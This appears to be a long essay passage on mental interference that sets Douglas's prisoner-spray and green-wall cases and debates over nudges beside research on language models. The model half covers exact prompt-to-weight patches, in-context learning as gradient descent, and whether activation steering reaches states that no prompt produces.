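Since both influences are insensitive to reasons, Douglas looks for another difference between them. The superintendent is entitled to choose the colour of her walls, but presumably not the chemistry of her prisoners' brains, so perhaps the spray exceeds her proper sphere of influence. His dilemma about such spheres applies here too. Either the objection is really about bodies, or it depends on a fault in how the spray changes minds. Her role does not explain what that fault is, since it allows her to change prisoners' minds in other ways, such as truthfully telling a man that he will be released tomorrow or reducing aggression by education.

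He then considers the suggestion that an influence is more transparent if it works through perception. Defenders of nudges (small changes to how a choice is presented, to steer people towards an option) often argue that people can monitor them, for example by looking at how a cafeteria has laid out its food. But the prisoners can see both the spray and the paint, and the superintendent announced both. They can observe slightly more of how the paint works, since they notice themselves seeing green, but the rest of the process is as hidden from them as the chemistry of the drug.

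The paint seems no easier to resist than the drug. A prisoner could shut his eyes to avoid the paint or wear a gas mask to avoid the drug, and Douglas stipulates that these are equally burdensome. Nobody seems able to look at a green wall and refuse to believe that it is green. A prisoner who accepts that it is green can't simply refuse to calm down, because the calming works through a subconscious process that he doesn't control. He might work himself into a rage to counteract it, but Douglas stipulates that this would work equally well against the drug.

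Responding to reasons is different from being in control. The belief that a wall is green, for example, is about as involuntary as a belief can be, but it is extremely sensitive to the evidence.

Douglas says that the spray still seems worse after all these stipulations, so neither transparency nor resistibility can explain the feeling. That follows only if people accept the stipulations. When Specker and her colleagues told survey respondents that a pill and a video game were equally safe, many apparently did not believe them. Douglas's readers may likewise still imagine a spray that is riskier or harder to resist than the one he describes.

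He ends with three options:

- **The spray's effect on minds is no more objectionable than the paint's.** The objection to the spray must then be mainly about bodily invasion. But Antiviral Spray invades the body just as much, so the calming spray would be little worse than the antiviral one, which is hard to accept. It would also be odd for the bodily effects to explain the objection when the mental effects seem more significant.
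- **The paint's effect on minds is as objectionable as the spray's.** This too is counterintuitive, and it casts suspicion on many changes to people's surroundings that most of us consider harmless, including many nudges.
- **There is a difference, but nobody can explain it.** This keeps the intuitions at the price of leaving them without support.

Douglas does not choose between these options. Each answers the moral question, but none changes how the reasons test classifies the two influences. A reader who takes the third option has to say that something other than sensitivity to reasons distinguishes the spray from the paint.

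### The line in *Protecting Minds*

In *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference*, Douglas (2024) tries to say when influencing a mind amounts to interfering with it. He counts it as interference to make someone believe that it will soon rain by stimulating her neurons, but not to tell her the forecast truthfully or point at the dark clouds. Between these cases he finds a large grey area that includes deception, threats, rhetoric, framing effects and suggestive association. He settles for a sufficient condition, which is that an influence is interference if it works by purely physical means, without any mental process. The calming spray meets this condition. The paint doesn't, because seeing is a mental process, but it could still be interference, since Douglas doesn't claim that the condition captures every kind.

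Douglas's 2026 book *Protecting Minds* goes further, defending a right against some actions that alter people's mental states through processes insensitive to the reasons that bear on the alteration. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026) adds that the alteration must be significant. The right also covers subliminal images and loot boxes, which work by conditioning, so a picture that enters through the eyes can fall on the same side of the line as an electrode. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* (2024) similarly analyses the right to mental autonomy as a right to form attitudes in light of reasons, to explain why rational argument is permissible and pharmacological manipulation is not.

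The green walls belong with the calming spray under the criterion in *Protecting Minds*. That looks like a qualified step towards the second of the 2018 options, because the right covers only some processes that are insensitive to reasons, and a colour that eases a bad temper may change a prisoner too little to infringe it. An influence can therefore be insensitive to reasons without wronging anyone.

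The qualification matters because so much everyday influence falls on that side. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of the research it funds, the most important objection to such a right is that it would condemn mundane and widely accepted influences, including some standard marketing techniques. Douglas accepts part of this consequence in *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"*, a short piece about the book. He thinks that some familiar kinds of online influence do wrong us, as do drastic ones such as secretly giving someone a mind-altering drug.

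The reasons test also divides the grey area of 2024. Framing effects fail it because they change a person's choice without changing the reasons for it. For example, a patient might agree to an operation when her surgeon says that 90% of patients survive, but refuse if he said that 10% die. Threats generally pass, since the person threatened is responding to a reason. A man who hands his wallet to a mugger with a knife has a good reason to do so, and he would have kept the wallet if he had known the knife was fake.

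Lies often pass the test as well. If the friend had forged a surveyor's report of damp, the woman would have treated it as she would a real one, and a report of a dry cellar would have left her wanting the house. One could make lies fail by starting the process with the liar, who would have forged the report whatever the state of the cellar. But then the test would no longer be about what happens inside the person influenced, which is where the case of the scrupulous neuroscientist suggested looking. It seems better to accept that lies and threats can work through someone's sensitivity to reasons, and that something else makes them wrong.

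### Whether nudges give reasons

Nudges are the main disputed case. Critics say they bypass reasoning, and many defenders agree but reply that such influences are unavoidable. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, Levy rejects the shared premise that nudges bypass reasoning. He argues that a well-designed nudge gives people a reason, and that the mental processes it triggers exist to handle such reasons.

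Suppose a prison cafeteria puts the healthiest food at eye level and tells the prisoners why. More of them choose it, because people tend to favour whatever stands out. According to Levy, this is because people take a prominent option to be an implicit recommendation. It is often reasonable to follow a recommendation, so it can also be reasonable to follow one made by arranging a shelf.

Douglas replies, in *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*, that people may perceive a recommendation without recognising one. He imagines a woman who treats every receipt she finds on the ground as a tip to visit the shop that issued it. Occasionally someone has dropped a receipt for that purpose, but even then she hasn't recognised a recommendation, because she would have perceived one anyway. Likewise, most people probably respond to the food's prominence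 whether or not anyone intended it as advice.

The evidence is mixed. In one experiment that Douglas cites, people whose choice came with a default were more likely than others to say that they had chosen what the experimenters wanted, which fits Levy's view. In another, only 3 of 91 people exposed to a food-placement nudge could identify it afterwards, and the nudge worked equally well whether or not the experimenters disclosed their motives. Douglas thinks that disclosure should have strengthened the nudge if people were tracking a recommendation. This doesn't quite follow, because people who already assumed that the food was there on purpose would learn nothing from the disclosure. Telling some customers that the staff had stocked the shelf at random would be a more informative test, because the nudge should then lose much of its force if Levy is right.

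Levy could stop appealing to recommendations and say that a nudge gives people a reason whenever their response is sensitive to whether they have that reason. Prominently placed food might prompt prisoners to think about what they ought to eat. Or, as Douglas suggests, the nudge might happen to work best on people with high blood sugar, who have a special reason to eat healthily. Douglas knows of no evidence that nudges typically track reasons in either way, but he argues that on this reading some neurointerventions would give reasons too.

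His example is a spray containing the hormone that the body produces when it is dehydrated. Prisoners drink too little in the cool cafeteria, so the staff announce the spray and release it, and some prisoners take water they would otherwise have left. Andreas Schmidt, another defender of nudges, counts a way of deciding as rational to the extent that it reliably achieves the person's ends in her environment. Relying on thirst generally does this, and the spray makes it more reliable in a cool room. By Schmidt's standard, the spray makes the prisoners more rational. If it also affected only dehydrated prisoners, it would track their reasons for drinking at least as well as a nudge that worked best on people with high blood sugar would track those people's reasons.

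Douglas presents this as a challenge to those who oppose all nonconsensual neurointerventions on the ground that they fail to treat people as rational, and to those who defend nudges on the ground that nudges do treat people as rational. (In *The Mere Substitution Defence of nudging works for neurointerventions too*, he similarly challenges the defence that nudges only replace existing influences with others of the same kind.) It is less of a challenge to the reasons test, because the test doesn't require every drug to fail. A drug that really did respond to someone's reasons would belong on the sensitive side.

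However, tracking one fact is a very low standard. A person's pupils widen in the dark, when she has good reason to let in more light, but nobody would call this responding to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza set a higher standard by requiring a pattern. The sprayed prisoner's thirst depends on his need for water and on little else, while his decision to drink depends on far more. If he learned that the water was contaminated, he would still be thirsty but would decide not to drink it.

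The same distinction applies to the food at eye level. A prisoner who reaches for a prominent apple will stop if he sees that it is rotten, so his choice is sensitive to reasons. The extra pull that the apple gets from its position may not be, since a doughnut in the same place would get it too. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that people can reason well while someone nudges them, because the heuristics involved are often good rules that people can set aside when they see a better way to reason. The pull itself could still be insensitive to reasons even if Parmer is right. Parmer also warns that designers can rely on people's good reasoning to lead them to the designers' own ends.

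### A tranquilliser, a photograph and a habit

A woman is too frightened about money to open her bills. Her doctor prescribes a tranquilliser, her dread fades, and she reads the bills and sells her car. The fading of her dread was not sensitive to reasons, because the drug would have calmed her whatever she owed. Her decision to sell the car was, because she would have kept it if the bills had been smaller. Since the drug caused both changes, its influence does not fall entirely on one side of the line.

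Douglas shows that examining a single stage of the process won't settle the matter. If every stage had to respond to reasons, even plain advice would fail the test, since spoken advice begins by vibrating an eardrum. If only the last stage had to, his thirst drug would pass whenever the prisoners stopped to consider whether they wanted water, and he thinks using it would still fail to treat them as rational.

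But an eardrum passes on the difference between "the spinach is full of vitamins" and "the spinach is contaminated", while a tranquilliser passes on nothing about the woman's debts, which she learns about from the bills. The tranquilliser's role is more like that of reading glasses. One could measure whether it improves her thinking by checking whether her decisions match the size of her debts better than before. A dose strong enough to stop her caring about the debts would make the match worse.

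Emotional appeals can fall on the sensitive side of the line, because fear and pity can be responses to reasons. Suppose a doctor shows a heavy smoker a photograph of a diseased lung along with sound figures on his risk of cancer, and the smoker is frightened and quits. If he would have been just as frightened by the same photograph with figures showing a tiny risk, the evidence made no difference and the change fails the test, even though the evidence was good. If the lower figures would have reassured him, the change passes. Two smokers could therefore quit after seeing the same photograph and figures, with only one of them responding to the evidence.

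Some cases fall in between. The smoker may have known the figures for years without taking them seriously until he saw the photograph. In that case the photograph worked partly as the tranquilliser did, by removing an obstacle, though here the obstacle was a lack of fear. A doctor who uses such a photograph honestly is relying on the fear being in proportion to the risk.

Rewards are harder to place, because they can change behaviour either by giving someone a reason or by forming a habit. In another of Douglas's cafeteria cases, prisoners who choose healthy food get more time in the games room. A prisoner who picks the salad in order to play table tennis is responding to a new reason. But if he keeps picking it out of habit for months after the scheme has ended, his behaviour hasn't changed even though the original reason has gone. He still has health reasons to eat salad, but only by luck,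 since training with the same reward could have given him a taste for doughnuts. Psychologists use much the same test to distinguish habits from purposeful actions in animals. They train a rat to press a lever for food, make the food unappealing, and see whether the rat still presses. After brief training it usually stops, but after long training it often continues.

So conditioning doesn't automatically fail the test. In exposure therapy, a man with a phobia spends time near calm dogs until his fear fades. If the dogs had bitten him, it would have grown. His fear responds to evidence of how dangerous the dogs are, even if he doesn't think of it as evidence. By contrast, a loot box is designed with unpredictable prizes, which can keep a player paying after they have stopped being worth the money. Insofar as they do, her urge to open the next box no longer depends on whether she has reason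 to.

### Two lines that cross

The table compares the reasons test with the route an influence takes. It classifies routes as Bublitz and Merkel do. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* quotes them as counting even unnoticed sights and sounds as sensory.

| | Sensitive to reasons | Insensitive to reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Through the outward senses** | A friend's evidence of damp changes a buyer's mind | Green walls calm an angry prisoner |
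| **By another route** | The same evidence, heard through a brainstem implant, changes her mind | A sprayed drug calms an angry prisoner |

The standard examples of direct and indirect influence mostly fall in two opposite corners, with argument at the top left and drugs at the bottom right, which probably explains why the two lines are so easy to mistake for one. The other corners show that the lines are different. A defender of step 4 can therefore accept the reasons line and still deny that there is a principled line between direct and indirect influence. But she can't infer from the shared physical medium that no principled line divides influences at all.

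Of the two exceptional corners, the bottom left is nearly empty, because few devices can yet carry reasons into a brain without using the ordinary senses. The top right is much fuller, containing background music, shop design, jingles, framing effects, subliminal images and even some teaching. A child who learns her tables by chanting would have learned that 7 × 8 is 54 if her teacher had chanted that, though she can later check it by counting. So anyone who judges whether an influence is sensitive to reasons by the route it takes will mostly err by assuming that whatever comes in through the eyes and ears must appeal to reason.

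## How prompts, steering and weight changes can produce the same output in a language model

Given a language model and a prompt, researchers can calculate a change to the numbers inside the model that produces the same output without the prompt. The calculation is exact and takes a few lines of algebra, but it works for only one input at a time. This is much like naming the drug and dose that would change a person's brain exactly as a given sentence does, which nobody can do.

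### From prompt to output

A language model predicts how a text will continue. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The model passes these vectors through many layers of arithmetic and ends with a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

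A language model's output depends on two sets of numbers, its weights and its activations. Training sets the weights, which stay fixed while the model answers. The model computes the activations from the weights and the input, so they change with every input. In a spreadsheet that calculates people's tax, the tax rates are like the weights and the figures for one taxpayer are like the activations.

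Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block has two main parts, attention and a feedforward network. Attention carries information between tokens. It compares each token's vector with the vectors of earlier tokens and mixes in more from those that match well. In "the trophy didn't fit in the case because it was too big", attention can bring information about the trophy into the vector for "it". The feedforward network handles each token's vector separately, and begins by multiplying it by a matrix, a grid of weights. So within a block, the rest of the prompt can affect a token's vector only through attention.

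The prompt is the text a user or programmer gives the model, and it may contain instructions, facts or worked examples. If a prompt says that "feu" goes with "fire" and "eau" with "water", and then gives "pain", a good model will answer "bread", even without an instruction to translate from French. This is in-context learning, in which a model learns a task or fact from its prompt while its weights stay fixed.

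Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights. It normally uses gradient descent, in which a program measures the model's error on some examples, works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce that error, and makes those small changes.

Engineers can also change what a model does without prompting or training it. In activation steering, they add a chosen vector to the model's activations while it runs. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues, 2025) describes a common way to find this vector, which is to run the model on contrasting prompts, such as polite and rude ones, and average the differences in its activations. In model editing, engineers calculate a change to selected weights, for example to replace one stored fact. Prompting seems to resemble speaking to a person, while steering and editing seem more like drugs and surgery.

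### A prompt rewritten as a weight change

Take one block and the token at which the model is about to make its prediction. Let *a* be the output of attention for that token without the context, meaning the part of the prompt we want to remove, and let *a*′ be the output with it. Let W be the weight matrix that comes next. We want a change D to the weights that makes up for the missing context:

W a′ = (W + D) a

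Multiplying out the right-hand side gives W a + D a, so D has to turn *a* into W(a′ − a). This matrix does so:

D = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / |a|²

Here aᵀ is *a* written as a row, and |a|² is the sum of the squares of its numbers. A column multiplied by a row gives a grid in which each entry is one number from the column times one from the row. Multiplying D by *a* confirms the formula, because the row aᵀ times the column *a* equals |a|², which cancels the |a|² underneath and leaves W(a′ − a). The formula fails only if *a* is all zeros.

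For example, suppose *a* is a vector of two numbers, and W leaves the first number alone and doubles the second. Without the context, *a* is (1, 1), so the result is (1, 2). The context changes *a* to (2, 1), so the result becomes (2, 2).

An engineer could get the same result by steering. The context added (1, 0) to the output of attention, so she removes the context and adds (1, 0) to that output herself. That gives (2, 1), which W turns into (2, 2).

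She could also change the weights by adding D to W. W(a′ − a) is (1, 0), aᵀ is (1, 1) and |a|² is 2, so D has 0.5 and 0.5 in its top row and zeros in its bottom row. W + D has the rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0, 2), which turn the original (1, 1) into (2, 2). The feedforward network therefore receives the same numbers in all three cases.

The same vector and patch produce different results for an input where *a* is (1, −1). The patch has no effect, because half of 1 plus half of −1 is zero, so the result is (1, −2), as with the original weights. The added vector still has its full effect, changing *a* to (2, −1) and the result to (2, −2).

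| Change made | Result when *a* is (1, 1) | Result when *a* is (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) | (1, −2) |
| Context in the prompt | (2, 2) | Depends on what attention takes from the context |
| Vector (1, 0) added | (2, 2) | (2, −2) |
| Patch D | (2, 2) | (1, −2) |
| 1 added to the top-left weight | (2, 2) | (2, −2) |

The context might change the second input differently, because attention compares each token with the context separately. Suppose it turned (1, −1) into (1, 0). The result would also be (1, 0), which neither the vector nor the patch reproduces. The formula gives a new patch for this input, with the rows (0, 0) and (1, −1), but the engineer would need another patch for the next input.

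The last row of the table shows that more than one patch works even for a single input. The formula comes from *Learning without training*, a 2025 paper by Dherin, Munn and colleagues at Google. The paper proves that the formula always gives the smallest patch that works, measured by the sum of the squares of its entries. It also proves that this patch has no effect on any input at right angles to *a*, which is why it did nothing to (1, −1).

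In a real block, a copy of attention's output skips the feedforward network and is added to the network's result at the end. Changing W can't correct that copy, so Dherin and colleagues also add the vector a′ − a to the network's biases, the constants it adds last. They point out that this vector closely resembles the ones used in steering, so in a full block the prompt's effect is reproduced partly by a weight edit and partly by an added vector. Attention in later blocks would also have drawn on the context, so each block needs its own corrections.

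### In-context learning as gradient descent

The idea that a prompt works like a short round of training is older than this formula. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) studied it on linear regression, where a model sees pairs of numbers x and y and has to predict y for a new x.

Suppose the prompt gives one example, in which x is 2 and y is 6, and asks for y when x is 3. Gradient descent could fit y = wx, starting with w at 0, so its prediction for the example is 6 too low. With a step size of 0.1, one step raises w by 0.1 × 6 × 2, or 1.2, and the prediction for the new x becomes 3.6. (More steps would bring w close to 3 and the prediction close to 9.) Attention can reach 3.6 without any w. It compares the new x with the old one by multiplying them, which gives 6, then multiplies that result by the old y and by 0.1 to get 3.6.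 Both methods multiply the same four numbers (0.1, 6, 2 and 3), but only gradient descent changes a weight.

Von Oswald and colleagues worked out by hand weights that make a single attention layer perform exactly one step of gradient descent. They had to leave out the softmax, which turns attention's comparison scores into proportions that add up to one. They then trained a layer of this kind on random regression problems with ten examples each, and it made almost the same predictions as gradient descent. They expected their findings "to only explain a limited part of a complex process" in language models.

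Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made the bolder claim that in-context learning in real language models is "implicit finetuning". They also dropped the softmax from attention. Attention's contribution from the prompt's examples can then be written as a matrix added to the model's existing ones, in the same form as the changes that gradient descent accumulates. Real models do have a softmax, so the algebra is only approximate for them, and the team also ran experiments for this reason.

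One experiment compared in-context learning with fine-tuning in two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, on six tasks such as judging whether a film review is favourable. Each model was tested with up to 32 examples in its prompt, and separately after one pass of fine-tuning on the same examples. Of the original model's mistakes that fine-tuning corrected, in-context learning also corrected 86% in the smaller model and 89% in the larger.

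This overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because in-context learning was usually the more accurate method, and a method that gets nearly everything right will also get right most of what another method does. On one set of film reviews, the smaller model scored 70.5% with no examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with the examples in its prompt. It is hard to see why the prompt would add 22 points and fine-tuning only 3 if the two processes were much the same.

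Dai and colleagues also measured how closely the two methods matched in the direction they pushed the models' attention output, on a scale where 1 means exactly the same direction. The averages were 0.19 and 0.23, compared with almost zero for random changes.

### Untrained models and shuffled examples

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison and found a fault in that score. Dai's group had scaled all the vectors to the same length before subtracting one from another. Deutch and colleagues calculated that with this scaling, two sufficiently large, unrelated random changes score 0.25, higher than either of Dai's averages. Without the scaling, the smaller model's average fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

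They also tried a control that the original study lacked, an untrained model with random weights, which couldn't learn anything from a prompt. Yet on four of five tasks its similarity score was at least as high as the trained model's. So the score didn't measure something the model had acquired along with the ability to learn in context. The control cast less doubt on a second measure, of how fine-tuning and in-context learning changed the way the models distributed their attention. The trained model scored much higher than the untrained one on one task (0.31 against 0.05) and somewhat higher on two others.

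Deutch and colleagues add a structural objection. A prompt's effect on one layer depends only on the layers before it, because a model computes forwards. Gradient descent traces the error back from the output, so the change it makes to a layer also depends on the later layers. The researchers devised a version of gradient descent that updates each layer using only the information available there. This version resembled in-context learning more closely on average, but the scores were still low. The first rose from 0.10 to 0.17 and the second from 0.27 to 0.34. The researchers accept that in-context learning and gradient descent might still correspond in a looser way.

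In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object that researchers had confused the hypothesis that some transformer could carry out gradient descent on its prompt with the hypothesis that models trained on ordinary text actually do so. Von Oswald's construction, which uses weights chosen by hand, supports the first hypothesis. His group also trained models, but on regression problems of the same kind as the new ones used to test them, and chatbots don't get such training.

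Shen and colleagues compared the construction with LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion weights. In a model of that size, the construction requires more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the attention matrices to be zero. LLaMA has far fewer zeros, even if very small weights are counted as zero. The construction also contains a constant that depends on the number of examples in the prompt and becomes infinite when there are none.

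Shen and colleagues also argue from the order of examples. Gradient descent on a batch averages the errors, so shuffling the examples makes no difference, whereas shuffling the examples in a prompt can change a model's answers considerably. When they put eight examples in ten different orders, the order affected LLaMA's in-context learning and gradient descent to different degrees. This is a good argument against equating in-context learning with plain gradient descent, but it doesn't rule out the version proposed by Dai and colleagues, whose fine-tuning took one example at a time in the order of the prompt and so could also depend on order. Shen and colleagues also found that the two methods behaved differently across several datasets, models and numbers of examples. They conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis.

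### Equivalence in modern models

Dherin and colleagues avoid some of these objections by making a weaker claim. Their formula doesn't require simplified attention, because it uses only the output of attention with and without the context, however the model computed it. They checked the formula on a ten-layer transformer trained on regression, and its layers' outputs agreed to about a millionth.

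D is called "implicit" because the hardware never computes it when a model answers a prompt, and the weights don't change. The formula describes a different computation that would have given the same output.

Two papers extended the result later in 2025. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) accounts for the way standard transformers rescale their activations inside each block, and covers every token in the input, not only the last. Its experiments used only small regression models. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) deals with the designs of recent language models, many of which have no biases and so no obvious place for the second correction. The correction can instead go, for example, in the scaling factors at the end of each block in Google's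 Gemma, or in the last matrix of the feedforward network in Meta's Llama. The proof also covers mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only some of several feedforward networks.

The proof has conditions. Goldwaser and colleagues prove that if a block ended by rescaling its output to a fixed length, with no adjustable weights after that, no patch could change the output's length. They say that no real model has this design.

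In one test, researchers asked Gemma 3 for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from the point of view of a slightly annoyed robot. For each new token, they calculated weight changes to replace the prompt and everything generated so far, then ran the patched model without that text. With 32-bit numbers, it chose the same token as the original model every time. With a less precise 16-bit format, agreement fell to 87.5% because one step can involve dividing by numbers close to zero, but a more stable version of the patch restored it to 100%. The method also worked with an image in the prompt, and on another model, Falcon. The tests covered only a handful of prompts, but the result is a theorem, so the main question was whether rounding errors would change the output.

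Calculating the patches saves no work, because Goldwaser and colleagues have to run the model on the full prompt and record each block's output before they can find weights that produce the same output without the prompt.

### One patch for many inputs

A patch would be more useful if it worked for more than one input. In the two-number example, adding the two patches gives a single matrix with the rows (0.5, 0.5) and (1, −1), which reproduces the context's effect on both inputs. But the same matrix also determines the change to any third input, and that change will usually differ from the context's effect. Real models use much longer vectors, so a single patch can match the context's effect on more inputs, but these models also process far more inputs.

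Mazzawi and colleagues therefore look for the best compromise by running the model on examples with and without an instruction and recording the difference at each block. The best fixed vector is the average of these differences. This is essentially the usual method for steering, and they suggest this explains why the method works. For the weights, they use least squares to find the matrix with the smallest total squared error over the examples.

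They tested the fixed patches on the 1-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, the smallest that Goldwaser's group used. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task in Mazzawi and colleagues | Instruction in the prompt | Fixed patch, no instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply or add a few numbers | 100 | 100 |
| Translate French words into English | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Translate Spanish words into English | 98.4 | 95.0 |
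| Name a country's capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| Look up one of 4 invented dictionary entries | 100 | 100 |
| Look up one of 32 invented dictionary entries | 100 | 91 |

For arithmetic, ten examples were enough to make the patch work as well as the instruction. The patch did much worse on capitals. The reason isn't obvious, since the model can presumably already produce the capitals and the patch only has to make it name one. The dictionary patches also failed badly when a question was worded differently from the examples.

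In another test, the model had to rewrite toxic comments politely. The patch reduced the share of toxic sentences from about 91% to 6%, as large a drop as the instruction produced. But the patched model's rewrites were less close in meaning to the reference rewrites than the instructed model's were (62 against 68 on a standard measure), so the patch didn't reproduce the instruction's full effect.

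### Rewriting a prompt and learning from it

It is now well established that the effect of a context can be rewritten as a weight change, for one input at a time. The proof gives almost no support to the claim that a model learns from its context as it would from training, because the formula also applies to a prompt full of gibberish, or to a model with random weights that can't learn from a prompt at all.

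Dherin and colleagues replaced attention with a recurrent network, an older design that processes tokens one at a time and is worse at in-context learning. The formula still held, but the implied weight changes kept fluctuating as they added examples to the prompt, whereas with attention they gradually settled. So a prompt can have an equivalent weight change without that change amounting to good learning.

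The same paper shows that the weight changes implied by each added prompt token can be written as steps of gradient descent. Dherin and colleagues warn that this form alone is little evidence that the model is training itself, because any series of changes can be written this way. Suppose a single weight goes from 3 to 5 for no reason. Someone can define the "error" as −2 times the weight, so that a gradient step of size 1 raises the weight by 2, even though reducing that error need not make the model better at anything.

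The evidence would be stronger if the implied weight changes improved performance the way real training does. Dherin and colleagues compared these changes with actual fine-tuning on the same examples, and found that both reduced test error at a similar rate and moved the weights in similar directions. However, they again used a transformer trained on linear regression, so Shen's objection about the gap between such models and chatbots still applies.

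Goldwaser and colleagues acknowledge that being able to compress context into weights "does not imply" that a transformer carries out this learning algorithm. Yet in their conclusion they write that modern models "implicitly fine-tune themselves on their context". That is misleading if it means more than that some weight change could produce the same output as the context.

Some evidence suggests that the examples in a prompt often don't teach a model trained on ordinary text how to do a task. Dherin and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Min and colleagues, who replaced the correct answers in a prompt's examples with random ones and found that performance didn't fall dramatically. By contrast, training a model on random answers for long enough should make it much worse. One explanation is that the model already knows how to do the task, and the examples mainly show which task to do. But a later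 study by Wei and colleagues found that the effect depends on model size, and that larger models do start to follow examples with switched labels.

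## Whether prompting a model still differs in kind from altering its internals

Someone could apply the physical-mediation argument to language models, since engineers can replace a prompt with a change to a model's weights and get the same answer. A prompt changes a model's output only by changing its activations. Steering and any weight edit that affects the output also change the activations. They could conclude that prompting is no less direct than steering or editing, and that no principled line separates talking to a model from tampering with it.

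The first step is more secure for models than for brains because it follows from how the program works. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) writes it as a formula, in which the activations with an extra instruction in the prompt equal the activations without it plus a difference. The paper then looks for simple functions that approximate this difference, since the actual difference depends on the weights, both versions of the prompt and everything the model has written so far.

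But the formula would hold whatever the prompt did, because any two sets of numbers differ by some amount. The claim that prompting a model and altering its internals are alike in kind needs as much defence as the corresponding claim about brains did.

Nobody seems to have defended the full argument as it applies to models. Researchers who treat prompting and steering as alike mostly want to predict or control what models do, and they don't deny that there is a line between the two. Their results still help test where such a line might be.

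### Entering as text

Bublitz's definition of "direct" extends easily to models. If text is to a model what sights and sounds are to a person, then prompts influence the model indirectly because they enter as text, whereas steering and weight edits are direct interventions because they change the numbers inside it. This division also matches a practical difference, since a customer with a chat window can only type, while steering requires access to the model's internals.

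Soft prompts are harder to classify as either prompting or altering internals. A model normally looks up a vector for each token in its prompt. To make a soft prompt, engineers supply the vectors directly and adjust them by gradient descent until the model produces the output they want. The model's weights stay fixed, and the new vectors enter where token vectors would, but they need not match any token.

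Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, tried prefixes of 1 to 15 learned vectors. In one example they replaced four learned vectors with the nearest real tokens, which spelled two Czech words meaning "states" and "less". With those words in front of the request, the model answered much as it did without them, so the vectors' effect had not come from the meaning of the words.

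Soft prompts don't consist of tokens, but that alone doesn't make them a direct influence. Many models also accept pictures, which a program converts into vectors that needn't match any word either, and showing a model a picture is surely a way of giving it input. A better test is whether an influence uses a channel in the way that training has prepared the model to use it. By this test, a soft prompt resembles a flashing light that triggers a seizure, because it arrives through an ordinary channel but has an effect that ordinary input doesn't have.

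Fine-tuning has features of both prompting and altering a model's internals. The model processes the example text as it would a prompt, but a separate program then makes the lasting change by adjusting the weights according to its own rule. A human parallel would be a pupil who hears questions and answers them aloud, while a surgeon adjusts her synapses after each answer to make the right one more likely next time.

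The parallel with surgery exaggerates how much fine-tuning differs from ordinary learning. A pupil's synapses also change by rules that she didn't choose and knows nothing about. Those rules operate inside her head, but it is hard to see why their location should matter in itself. A more important difference seems to be that fine-tuning pushes the model towards whatever answer the examples contain. If they give Sydney as the capital of Australia, the program will adjust the weights to make "Sydney" more likely, however strongly the model's other training supports Canberra.

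### Steered states that no prompt produces

Perhaps steering differs from prompting because it puts a model into states that no prompt could produce. Mishra and colleagues argue that the function from prompts to activations is not surjective, meaning that some activations correspond to no prompt, and they prove that steered activations are almost surely among these.

A model can read only so many tokens at once, so there are finitely many prompts, and they produce finitely many activation vectors. If activations are real numbers, with unlimited decimal places, there are infinitely many possible vectors, and prompts produce almost none of them. It remains to show that steering produces a vector that no prompt does, rather than one that happens to match another prompt's.

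The proof treats the distance between a steered activation and a prompted one as a function of the model's weights. Functions of this type are either zero everywhere or zero with probability zero when the weights are drawn at random. The proof therefore needs only one setting of the weights at which the distance isn't zero, and the paper constructs such settings. An earlier result by Nikolaou and colleagues extends the argument from random weights to trained ones. The proof covers the usual steering vectors. It also covers a vector chosen to match another prompt at one token, since the match will almost surely fail at the next token.

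The proof doesn't account for the fact that real models store each number in a limited number of bits. Suppose the activations for one token at one layer are 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each. That makes 65,536 bits, or 2^65,536 possible vectors. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token in a prompt contributes about 15.6 bits, and 65,536 divided by 15.6 is about 4,200. Prompts longer than about 4,200 tokens therefore outnumber the possible vectors, so some of them must share a vector.

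This removes the guarantee that some vectors are unreachable, but it doesn't show that a prompt can produce every vector, because millions of long prompts might all produce the same few. The calculation also covers only one token. To match a steered model throughout a 100-token reply, a prompt would have to reproduce 100 vectors in a row, and prompts outnumber the possible sequences of 100 vectors only when they are at least about 420,000 tokens long.

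A more basic difficulty is that the proof concerns exact matches. A steering vector a billionth of the normal length would also put a model in a state that no prompt produces, though it would probably never change a word of the output. If that counts as a difference in kind, nobody has reason to care about it. The important question is whether some prompt comes close enough to the steered state, and Mishra and colleagues leave that to future work.

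The researchers steered three small models, each with about a billion weights or fewer, and used an algorithm that tries every token in the vocabulary at each position to find the prompt behind a set of activations. It recovered the prompts from ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones, because no token came close to matching them. When the researchers took the nearest tokens anyway, these mostly spelled out the original prompt, which produced the unsteered answer. A version of one model compressed to 4-bit numbers gave similar results.

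The algorithm searches only for prompts as long as the original, so the researchers also tried longer ones that began with up to 64 examples of the steered model's answers. With 32 or more examples, the model began to behave much like the steered model. But its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. In another test, the researchers told a model to copy a steered answer. It did so word for word, but its activations still didn't match the steered ones.

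The copying test also counts against the paper's stronger claim that no real prompt produces the steered model's *behaviour*. The proof is about activations, and different activations can produce the same words.

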